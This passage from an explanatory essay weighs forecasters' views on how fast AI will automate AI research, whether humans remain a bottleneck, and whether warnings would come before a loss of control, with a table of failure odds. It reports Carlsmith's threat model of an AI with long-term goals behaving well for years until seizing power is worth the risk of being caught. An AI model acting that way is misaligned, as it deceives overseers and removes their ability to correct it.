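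The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that models are less useful because they learn poorly on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks this limits today's models but now expects superintelligence by 2030. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes the direction of change from its speed and scale. A person can accept that AI will eventually do most AI research and still doubt that this will happen within a few years, or that the world will be unrecognisable shortly afterwards.

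### Where the numbers come from

Much of the disagreement about speed is about whether people will remain a bottleneck. Narayanan argues in a September 2026 post that they will. Software teams that have AI write nearly all their code still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. Narayanan expects AI to take over any research task that someone can specify, leaving people the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. Kokotajlo expects AI to learn that work too.

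Narayanan welcomes the bottleneck because it keeps people able to oversee the process, and he warns that control could break down if AI improves itself in a closed loop without them. This is much closer to Kokotajlo's view than the phrase "normal technology" suggests. They disagree about whether AI will soon be able to improve itself this way, and about how large the effects would be if it did.

A second disagreement is whether warnings would come before an irreversible loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face was a clear warning, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that they would. But Carlsmith noted that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until seizing power became worth the risk of being caught. More capable systems could therefore fail without anyone noticing, even though clumsy ones have failed visibly.

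Warnings help only if institutions act on them. Carlsmith took some hope from history, since nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors, and most countries have avoided human cloning. But competition discourages caution, and rapid progress leaves less time to respond.

A rough calculation shows how these disagreements combine. It assumes that the public gets two serious warnings a year until AI becomes too capable to contain, and that each warning has the same independent chance of producing an adequate response. The last two columns give the probability that no warning produces one.

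| Time left | Warnings | If each has a 30% chance of an adequate response | If each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 49% | 90% |
| 5 years | 10 | 3% | 60% |
| 14 years, roughly Erdil's median | 28 | Less than 0.01% | 24% |

If institutions are responsive, the chance of failure depends almost entirely on whether Kokotajlo's timeline or Erdil's is right, but if they are unresponsive, the chance is large even with 14 years. The table understates the chance of failure on longer timelines, because a government that ignores one warning is more likely to ignore the next. It also doesn't give the probability of disaster, since the systems might turn out not to need correcting.

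It is still unclear how institutions will respond to the warnings of 2026. Anthropic's training delay and the European Commission's questions are only first steps. In a statement that Narayanan quotes with approval, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today. It also wrote that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", but OpenAI itself would decide what counts as safe.
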